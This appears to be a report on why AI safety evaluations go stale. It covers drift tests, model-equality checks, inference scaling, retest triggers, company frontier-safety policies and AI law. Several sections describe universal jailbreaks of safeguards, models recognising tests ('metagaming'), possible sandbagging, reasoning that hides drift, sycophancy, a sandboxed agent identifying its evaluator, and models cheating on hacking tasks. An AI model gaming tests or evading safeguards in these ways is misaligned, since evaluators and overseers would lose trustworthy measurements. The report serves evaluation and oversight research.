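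### Memory, and models that learn in service

So far, the weights of these models have changed only when a developer trained and deployed a new version. Memory adds a kind of drift that differs from user to user. When a chatbot recalls earlier conversations, the software adds stored text to the model's input along with the new message. The model may therefore treat someone who has used it for a year differently from a new user, even though its weights are the same. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

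Evaluators usually exclude memory on purpose. Both Vasilyev and Kirgis et al. used temporary chats so that earlier conversations couldn't influence later ones. This makes comparisons cleaner, but the results apply best to users without a chat history. Kirgis et al. suspect that memory makes a chatbot more likely to reinforce delusions, but they could not test this.

Continual learning would go further, because the weights themselves would change while the model served users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from every suggestion that users accept, reject or correct. In tests before release, it refuses to write malware. Over the following months, users push back on some refusals, mostly for legitimate reasons, and the assistant learns that giving in usually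 satisfies them. It then refuses less often, although nobody has attacked it or decided to change it. It may also pick up hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons.

Safety training is especially vulnerable to this process because neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, and what a model learns about refusing harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it knows. Developers can delete a harmful document from a chatbot's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Constant testing could also teach the model how to pass the tests.

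The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that, as of January 2026, frontier models did not yet learn continually at scale. But the GPT-4o update showed a slower version of the same mechanism. OpenAI collected users' approval, trained on it and got a model that sought approval too much. Because the change came in one update, OpenAI could undo it in a day. A model that learned continually might drift just as far in small steps, with no obvious version to restore.

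The initiative suggests requiring developers to keep a learning model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and to evaluate it again if it drifts further. It also suggests logging what a model learns and separating the components that hold safety behavior from those that learn. The distance limit depends on measuring how far a model has moved, which is already difficult for today's models.

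### How much a model disagrees with itself

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on two occasions. A test for drift has to account for this noise floor, the amount of variation in answers when the model itself has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues tested a single version of each of two models and found inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

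Setting the temperature to zero, where a provider still allows it, doesn't remove the noise. Vasilyev cites work by Atıl and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by up to 15% between runs.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, measured the noise floor with what he calls a null test. He put the same questions twice to each of 40 model versions and settings and compared the two sets of answers, so the true difference was zero. On questions about whether the model would seek more power or resources than it needed, the share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs. Nearly all of this noise came from the models' own randomness rather than from the AI model that graded the answers. Adding questions would therefore improve the test far more than using a better grader.

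In his null test, Kaplan also correctly treated each question as the independent unit. He used six paraphrases of each question, written by another AI model, and answers to paraphrases tend to agree. Sixty answers to one question are therefore much weaker evidence than sixty answers to sixty questions.

Some noise appears only between sessions. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points depending on which server instance ran it. Vasilyev found that every chatbot's answers differed more between consecutive days than within the same day, probably because he shuffled the list of items each day but kept the same order for both runs within a day. Any change to the prompt, including the order of a list, may therefore look like drift.

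### A test for drift, step by step

The procedure below follows the logic of Kaplan's method, adapted for someone who can only send requests to a model and read the answers.

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts on the behavior that matters, and fix the system prompt, reasoning setting, tools and grader.
2. Put every prompt to the model several times, and save every answer. This is the baseline.
3. Do the same again while the model is presumably unchanged, preferably on other days. This is the null comparison.
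4. Use the spread in the null comparison to set a threshold that chance alone would rarely cross.
5. Repeat the run later, grade both sets of answers with the same grader, and see whether the difference crosses the threshold.

The grader needs a pinned version too. Kirgis and colleagues graded both of their runs with the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5. Once OpenAI retires that snapshot this month, anyone who wants to add a run from a third date will have to choose another grader and regrade all the saved conversations.

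Suppose an evaluator sends each of 40 harmful requests ten times, which gives 400 answers per run. The model refuses 360 times (90%) in the baseline and 364 times (91%) in the null comparison. The refusal rate for a single request can change by much more than this one point. For example, the model might refuse one request eight times in the first run and all ten times in the second. Suppose the standard deviation of the 40 per-request changes is 13 points.

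The standard error of the average change is 13 divided by the square root of 40, or about 2.1 points. At the usual 5% level, a change must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points, to be statistically significant. A month later the model refuses 336 times, or 84% of the time. This is 6 points below the baseline, so the evaluator concludes that the model's refusals have probably changed.

A test with a threshold of 4 points would miss a true 4-point drop about half the time, because chance pushes some measurements up and others down. It would miss a true 2-point drop about five times in six. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that a test would find 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or 5.8 points in this example. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions, so the evaluator would need 160 harmful requests to detect a drop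 of about 3 points.

If the baseline and the null comparison ran on the same servers on the same day, they don't include the difference of up to 3 points that Kaplan found between server instances. Adding those 3 points raises the threshold to about 7, so the drop from 90% to 84% no longer exceeds it. Adding questions can't reduce this variation, but null comparisons on several different days can measure it.

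Evaluators also need to allow for repeated testing. One who runs the test weekly at the 5% standard should expect two or three false alarms a year. A 0.1% standard would make false alarms rare, but it would raise the threshold to 6.8 points and the smallest detectable drift to about 8.5. It may be better to keep the looser threshold and rerun the test before acting on an alarm.

To test whether Claude Sonnet 5 had really changed on the six days when it gave a different training date, Vasilyev took the average length of its comments on each of 29 days. If the six days had nothing special about them, many other choices of six days would differ from the rest by as much as these did. Of the 475,020 possible choices, fewer than 1 in 10,000 did. This permutation test needs no assumptions about how the noise is distributed.

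But the days have to be chosen independently of the scores. Vasilyev picked the five unusual days of Claude Opus 5 by looking at its scores, so a test on those days would have been circular. He instead compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all days from the release onward, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

### Comparing whole answers

A refusal rate shows only one kind of change. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares the full text of a model's answers. It needs no grader, and the tester doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for.

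The tester sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the service being tested, and collects several answers from each. For any two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). If both sources are the same model, answers from different sources should match about as closely as answers from the same source. The test statistic is the average match among the reference model's answers, plus the average match among the service's answers, minus twice the average match between the two sets.

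Suppose 50-token answers match in 12 positions on average within each group, but in only 9 between the groups. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this many times. If only 5 of 1,000 random splits give 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

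In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for typical alterations to a model, such as compressing the weights to save money or adding a hidden watermark to the text. It usually detected a small amount of extra training, even when that training was on computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the mildest alteration.

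Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, and was run by one of nine companies. The researchers counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and 11 of the 31 did. These included all of Perplexity's endpoints, and its version of one model was about as far from Meta's original as a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One author, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider learned of the results before publication.

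Nobody outside the developer has the weights of closed models such as GPT or Claude, so outsiders have no independent reference to compare the service with. They can compare its current answers with ones they saved earlier, which shows whether the model has changed since then but not whether the service was running the evaluated model in the first place. To check that, they would need the developer to release sample answers from the version it tested.

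Researchers have since applied the method to closed models sold by unofficial resellers, using the developer's own API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed significantly from OpenAI's on sets of mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove that a reseller's model is the same as the developer's, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

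A failed test also doesn't show whether the change matters for safety. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the size of the difference and the change in accuracy on coding problems. The method works well as an inexpensive way to detect a change, but a tester still needs prompts about specific behavior to find out what has changed.

### What such tests miss

Changes in rare behavior are the hardest to detect. Kaplan calculates that it takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a 0.4% rate of bad answers from a 0.9% rate. With 35 questions from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, his method could detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, which is a large change in a refusal rate.

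An average can also hide a change in one kind of behavior. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on subtly harmful medical advice and then tested it on seven kinds of behavior. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the share of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest fell by about 18 points. The problem is worse for behavior that no question covers, as OpenAI found with sycophancy.

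Reasoning can also conceal drift. In the main experiments, Kaplan trained versions of the same model on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers. When the models could reason before answering, the version trained on three-quarters harmful answers scored only 1.2 points lower on self-interest than a version trained entirely on good advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the difference. The model didn't seem to be hiding bad intentions, because its reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers.

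Kaplan tested only small open models that he had changed on purpose, not closed models or updates by providers. It is unclear whether reasoning hides as much in larger models. If it does, an evaluator should run the drift test at both the default reasoning setting and the lowest one the provider allows. Otherwise, a change to the default, like the one in Claude Code in March 2026, could expose behavior that the earlier tests missed.

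Finally, the evaluator's requests may not reach the part of the service that has changed. Suppose a fault lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 45%, but only on some servers. If those servers handle 16% of requests, the overall refusal rate drops by 7.2 points, and the test in the example above would probably detect the change. If they handle 1%, the drop is less than half a point, and the test has almost no chance of detecting it. A monthly test would also have had a good chance of missing the week in which Claude Opus 5 became more neutral. When a developer A/B tests a new version on a small group of users, an evaluator whose account is outside that group always gets the old model.

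## Why results lose force even when the model stays the same

Even if an evaluator has ruled out drift, and the provider still serves the same weights with the same settings and classifiers as on the day of the test, the old score may support the original conclusion less well than it did. The score is still a correct record of that day, but the conclusion also depended on what testers, attackers and defenders could do at the time.

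### An inability argument and its premises

Developers have often argued that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument and builds one for hacking. The paper starts from the easiest attacks that could do serious damage, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It then chooses test tasks to stand in for these attacks, runs the model on them in several setups, and compares the results with those of people at a known skill level.

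A short version might read: the model can't find and exploit software vulnerabilities as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, so it can't enable an attacker who lacks that skill to damage critical infrastructure. The "so" depends on several premises that can weaken after the test:

| Premise | What can weaken it later |
|---|---|
| The testers brought out as much ability as an attacker could | Better tools and larger budgets |
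| The test separates models that have the skill from models that lack it | The test becomes too easy |
| The model did its best in the test | Evidence that it recognized the test |
| The attacker couldn't do the damage without getting this skill from the model | New users, other models or weaker defenses |

An inability argument has no premise about safeguards, because Goemans and colleagues define inability as holding even without them. If the model does have the skill, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep attackers from using that skill, and new attacks can undermine that premise.

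In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quoted the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicting that inability arguments would fail within a year. They have since partly failed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026) classes all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in hacking and biology, where the company relies on safeguards. For the more dangerous Critical level in biology, OpenAI still makes an inability argument, because the models stayed below its indicative thresholds on all three tests.

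### Better tools and larger budgets

Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI capabilities can improve significantly without expensive retraining. Barnett and Thiergart cite that work in *Declare and Justify* (2024) when they ask whether evaluators have used every available enhancement. More recent measurements show how much a single model's score can change.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes how researchers spent two weeks refining the scaffold around a leading model, including its system prompt, tools and agent design. The model's success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

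Testers can also let the model work for longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, uses the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on hacking tasks was around 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and around 4 hours with 50 million. If a developer had set its danger threshold at one hour, the model would have been below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one.

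In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as failures. The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, which an attacker could easily afford. Evaluators pay far more in total because they need many tasks and several attempts at each.

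New releases can also make older models more capable, because a newer model can write the scaffold for an older one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) measured this with GPT-5.4-mini. When the model wrote its own scaffold, its accuracy on 3,900 test items rose by 17 to 22 percentage points. On the Codex platform, scaffolds written by stronger models raised it by 31 points, compared with 17 for its own. Some of the gain came from exploiting regularities in the test, so real attackers might not gain as much.

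MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that these gains stop past a certain number of tokens, regardless of when a model was released. But an evaluation may end before that point. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models in its analysis of AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

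### New attacks on safeguards

A safeguard test shows whether particular testers got past the safeguards using the attacks they knew. By late 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it had tested. Getting forbidden answers about biology took an expert 10 minutes on one system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later.

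The expert broke the first system with a vulnerability that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the second. Safeguard results can go out of date even if the system doesn't change. If somebody publishes the new attack and the provider doesn't block it, the next attacker may need only minutes to break the second system too.

The 2026 results don't show safeguards steadily improving. In the spring, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. It had help that real attackers lack, including access to the reasoning of the model that screens conversations,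 so its times aren't directly comparable with an ordinary user's.

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks. Without safeguards, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak, almost the same as with no jailbreak. With safeguards on, that jailbreak succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI made changes. The 0% applies only to that attack. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

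*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research organization FAR.AI on July 29, looks more reassuring. It reports no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated cost of $14,000. This is compatible with AISI's results, since the two groups had different access and FAR.AI measured cost. The estimate also covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried that month, and attackers keep developing new ones. In February 2026, for example, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Evaluators would need to recheck any older finding that such a system withstood every known automated attack.

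A new jailbreak can also weaken an ability result if the evaluators mistook refusals for failures. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, where the expert threshold was 80%, GPT-5.4 scored 65% with refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% with them counted as right. The higher figure is an upper limit, because the model might have got some of those questions wrong, but a user who got past the refusals would have a model closer to the threshold than the 65% score implies.

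### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen quickly. According to Transformer, the biology benchmark LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about errors in lab instructions, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access.

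OpenAI made 108 of the multiple-choice questions harder by rewriting them so that the model had to answer in its own words. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on this version, still below the expert threshold of 54%. The multiple-choice format probably accounted for much of the early saturation.

On two other biology tests, the best GPT-5.6 model beat the expert threshold but scored lower than GPT-5.5. OpenAI suggests that both tests may be saturated and that the differences could be noise. The top GPT-5.6 score on one test was only 48.0%, so noise seems a better explanation than saturation for that result.

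AISI's set of short hacking tasks is a clearer case. The best models released up to October 2025 completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert over eight hours, on every attempt. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI can still calculate time horizons only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens; without the limit, success rates are too high. The resulting horizons are useful for comparing models but understate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

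If a 2024 model failed a test that every current model passes, the failure is still evidence of weakness. Saturation does more to weaken claims that a model is no more dangerous than its predecessor, because two models with the top score look equal even if one is much more capable. Evaluators also can't use a saturated test to measure how much an older model would gain from better tools if that model already scored near the top.

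### Models that recognize tests

A model that realizes it is being tested may behave better than usual, or fail on purpose to hide an ability. If evaluators later learn that a model suspected it was being tested, its good behavior counts for less, even though the model hasn't changed. A test can also become easier to recognize after it is first run. For example, if someone publishes the questions, a model with web access could look them up.

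OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it "metagaming". Another model reads the tested model's written reasoning and flags passages that contain it. GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed slightly more often than GPT-5.5 on a suite of behavior tests, and especially in honesty tests with impossible coding tasks. OpenAI says results affected by metagaming can be treated much like those of a test whose questions were in the model's training data.

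This method counts only suspicions that the model writes down. Metagaming declined on some tests during training, but it's impossible to tell from the written reasoning alone whether the model had stopped suspecting a test or just stopped mentioning it. However, OpenAI found that the model is still poor at shaping its reasoning on request. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, it succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

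An evaluator can reduce the problem with realistic tests. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and found very little metagaming. Isolating an agent from the outside world isn't enough to disguise a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

So far, this weakens results about how a model behaves more than arguments that a model is incapable of something. As of December 2025, AISI had seen models underperform on purpose when told to, but had not detected one doing so on its own.

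### Changes around the model

The last premise in the inability argument concerns the attacker and the target. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires every safety case to state the scope in which it is valid, including who can access the model and how. Access can widen quickly, and a safety case for the GPT-5.6 preview that relied on the trusted partners' good intentions would have been valid only for the two weeks before general release.

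The way ordinary people use a model also changes. OpenAI used the replayed conversations to predict that about 8.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol replies would break its harassment policy. It acknowledges that such forecasts can go wrong as the mix of conversations changes, even if the model stays the same.

With AISI's improved scaffold, the model reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. An attacker could therefore run seven or eight attempts at once for the former price of one. An earlier conclusion that the model was too expensive to misuse on a large scale might no longer hold.

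The attacker may also have other models. In July 2026, AISI reported that leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. An attacker could use an open model for the steps that the evaluated model can't do or refuses to do. But the same trend can make an old warning about a closed model less important, because the model adds less danger once attackers can get similar help elsewhere.

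Results also depend on how well the targets are defended. AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, while OpenAI based its verdict on GPT-5.6 partly on failed attacks against hardened targets. Those failures offer little reassurance to an organization with poor security. OpenAI's case for broad access also depends on its conclusion that current models are better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, an advantage it warns may narrow.

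To guard against such changes, Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers monitor threats, revise the safety case when those threats change, and show that they can respond effectively. Developers of open-weight models have to anticipate more, since they can't withdraw released copies. Other industries already maintain safety cases this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes safety cases as a process that lasts for the life of a system, and traces their formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

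### Does an evaluation have a half-life?

*Version Drift*, a newsletter article, proposes the term "evaluation half-life" for the time an evaluation stays useful. It rejects a universal expiry date and argues that the half-life should depend on how much the system changes and how serious a mistake would be. The second factor doesn't really belong there, because a more serious risk doesn't make a result decay faster. It does mean that people should need less doubt about a result before they act.

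To measure a half-life, an evaluator would list specific conclusions, such as "this model performs below apprentice level." The evaluator would then retest the same model every few months with the best current methods and record when each conclusion stopped being true. The half-life would be the time it took for half of them to do so. Model retirement limits this method, because nobody can observe a two-year half-life if the provider retires the model after a year.

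A single half-life would also mislead people because different kinds of result decay at different rates. Suppose half of an evaluator's results concern safeguards and have a half-life of one month, while the other half concern abilities and have a half-life of twelve months. After about 2.75 months, half of all the results will no longer hold, including about 85% of the safeguard results but only about 15% of the ability results. Anyone using the 2.75-month figure for both would trust the safeguard results for too long and repeat the ability tests too soon.

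Similar differences appear within each kind. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budget far beyond its usual level on several benchmarks. On average, scores rose by about 12 percentage points on difficult mathematics problems and on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but by only 0.3 points on questions about health. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms.

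A strict half-life, like that of a radioactive element, also assumes that the same share of what remains decays in each period. Evaluation results are more likely to lose force in jumps, when someone builds a better scaffold or publishes an attack. How long a result holds depends on how far it is below the danger threshold. In AISI's example, the larger budget raised the model's time horizon sixfold. If the threshold were one hour, a sixfold gain would overturn a result of 40 minutes but would raise a result of 5 minutes only to 30.

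Findings that a model is dangerous generally stay valid longest, because the lower bound on ability that Barnett and Thiergart describe can only rise. Evaluators still have to check that the model's success was real, since AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A jailbreak of an open-weight model also lasts, because the developer can't fix copies that other people hold.

A model's failure is the next most durable result if the model fell far short of the threshold and the evaluator had already raised the budget until scores stopped improving. A finding that a safeguard held, or that the model behaved well in a scenario it may have recognized as a test, is likely to lose force soonest, because a new attack or a look at the model's reasoning can overturn it.

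## When to test again, and what may be carried over

Safety findings go out of date at different speeds, so no single retest date suits all of them. The first company policies nevertheless relied on one date and one number, and developers have since moved to looser rules. The rules differ in which event triggers a required reassessment and in how much of the old assessment the developer may keep.

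### Five triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last assessment | Slow changes that nobody has noticed or announced | Anything that happens between two dates |
| Growth in training compute | Large training runs, before there is a finished model to test | Gains from tools, longer reasoning and cheap further training |
| A measured gain in ability | Improvement from any source, if a test covers it | Behavior that no test covers, and gains on saturated tests |
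| A material change to the model, its tools or its users | Deliberate updates, before customers get them | Changes that the developer considers minor, and changes in the outside world |
| An incident | Failures that nobody thought to test for | Everything until something has gone wrong and someone has reported it |

Elapsed time is the only trigger that works when nobody has noticed a problem. In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings. Anthropic also revised its past rating for the risk that its models help someone make known chemical or biological weapons to a worse one. A rule triggered by material changes can't require a retest over a gap that nobody knows about, but a rule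 based on dates at least makes the company look again.

Growth in compute is the easiest trigger to apply early, because a developer knows how much compute it is using before it has a model to test. Companies usually count "effective compute", which multiplies the growth in raw computing by the gain from better algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which both grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a rule requiring new tests after every fourfold increase would apply about every 7.6 months (ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years). A twofold rule would apply every 3.8 months and a sixfold rule every 9.8 months. None of these rules would have required new tests when AISI raised a model's hacking score with a better scaffold, because AISI didn't train the model.

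A measured gain in ability is the most relevant reason to test a model again, but finding one already requires testing. The usual solution is to run quick automated tests often and the full set only when the quick ones show a jump. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, schedules the quick tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools or new teams get the model. METR does not present this draft as its own recommendation. Quick tests also miss the same things as the full set. The ai.rud.is post reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, so a further gain might not show up on them.

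The other two triggers depend on people's judgment and honesty, because somebody has to decide that a change is material, or recognize an event as an incident and report it. The incident trigger is more useful if it also covers near misses and problems with similar models, because a developer can then learn from a failure before its own customers suffer one.

### How company rules moved

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, three months later, required them after a twofold increase or a major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If effective compute was growing about ninefold a year, the three-month intervals in Anthropic's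 and Google's policies would nearly always have triggered tests before the compute thresholds did.

Anthropic found its original testing interval too short. In a review of its policy's first year, still available on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted finishing its latest tests three days late. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In October 2024 it therefore extended the interval to six months, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The new rule counted six months of post-training improvements accumulated since the last assessment. Anthropic also stopped specifying the tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. A longer interval probably improves each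 result, but it also means that a wrong result stands for longer.

The rewrite of February 2026, version 3.0, changed the unit of assessment. Under version 3.4, in force from July 8, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every model the company has released and still offers, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic doesn't publish one with each release. It owes a separate analysis between reports only in two cases:

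- It releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days.

Each Risk Report describes Anthropic on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says this is because it holds these reports to a higher standard than its system cards and wants them to stay applicable for several months, which is hard if staff have to include last-minute changes. One benefit is that a superseded model stays under review for as long as Anthropic serves it. But a model released the day after a coverage date could wait up to seven months for its first Risk Report, and until then customers would have only its system card.

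OpenAI replaced its multiple in April 2025 with a list of situations. Version 2 of its framework covers each new frontier model, any change to deployment that means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, and any incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability. OpenAI said it could now improve models without major new training runs and needed automated tests that could keep up. Google DeepMind also dropped its figures in favor of testing its most powerful models regularly.

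METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, found that nine of twelve published company policies covered the timing or frequency of evaluations. The other three came from Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

The companies had good reasons to move away from the early numbers, which measured the wrong thing once much of the improvement came after the main training run. But an outsider could check whether three months had passed, whereas Anthropic itself decides whether a model is "significantly more capable", and customers mostly learn of the decision by noticing that no new analysis has appeared.

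### What the law requires

The most detailed legal rules are in the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups led by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and others. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before putting one of the most capable models on the market, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment and gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

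The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer, new uses, and serious incidents or near misses with the model or a similar one. They also include better evaluation methods, so a report may need updating even if the model hasn't changed. If the signatory changes the model on purpose, it must finish the assessment and the report before customers get the new version. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them.

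There is also a periodic rule. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report;
- the signatory will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month; or
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk.

The first exception weakens the periodic rule by exempting unchanged models from the six-month update, however much attackers have improved. Only the general duty to act on reasonable grounds then applies. The periodic rule also matters less for developers that release often, because it stops covering a model that is no longer among its developer's most capable, even if many customers still use it. OpenAI, for example, superseded GPT-5.6 Sol after 75 days.

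"Similarly safe or safer" is the Code's main provision for carrying results over. A signatory compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference must have completed the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have reached the market before the Code was published. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

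1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

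If a model qualifies, the signatory doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, so it doesn't have to give them the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most tests. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts it skipped. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. Once the developer has shown that the largest is safe, it can rely on that work for the other two if it gives them similar safeguards.

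The provision is sensible for a smaller model in the same family, but the clause about older models is weak. It lets a model serve as a reference because it was on the market before July 2025, even if nobody ever assessed it to the Code's standard.

American state laws are less specific about testing. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. They must review those frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

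New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incident reports. These reports can alert the authorities that an old assessment may have failed, but they don't replace a new one.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. If a developer replaced its models as quickly as OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, four or five generations would pass between audits. The audits can establish whether a company follows its own procedures, including its rules for testing again, but they will come too late to check most individual test results.

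### Re-testing only what has changed

The Code lets signatories keep the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", but gives no method for choosing them. One method is to list the premises of the old safety argument, mark those that the change affects, and retest only these.

Suppose a developer assessed version 4.0 of a model and now wants to issue a point release, a small update within the same generation. Version 4.1 comes from the same main training run, but it has had extra training on long programming tasks and has a new tool that lets it run code unattended for hours. The developer has kept the same classifiers.

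| Premise in the argument for 4.0 | Does the change affect it? | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Customers get the version the testers had | Yes | Records the new snapshot and tests that one |
| Scores had stopped rising at the largest token budget | Yes, since 4.1 may make better use of a long run | Repeats the test with larger budgets |
| The model solves 20% of expert-level hacking tasks, and the danger threshold is 50% | Yes | Repeats the hacking tasks, with the new tool |
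| The model gives novices little help with biological weapons | Probably not | Runs a short check, and keeps the old result if the scores match |
| The classifiers stop known jailbreaks | Indirectly | Repeats the attacks on 4.1 |
| Nobody has published a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards | No, but time may have | Searches for new attacks |

The fifth line is easy to get wrong. The classifiers are the same, but the developer tested them on 4.0's outputs. A model that works for hours can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, and that pattern may be new to the classifiers.

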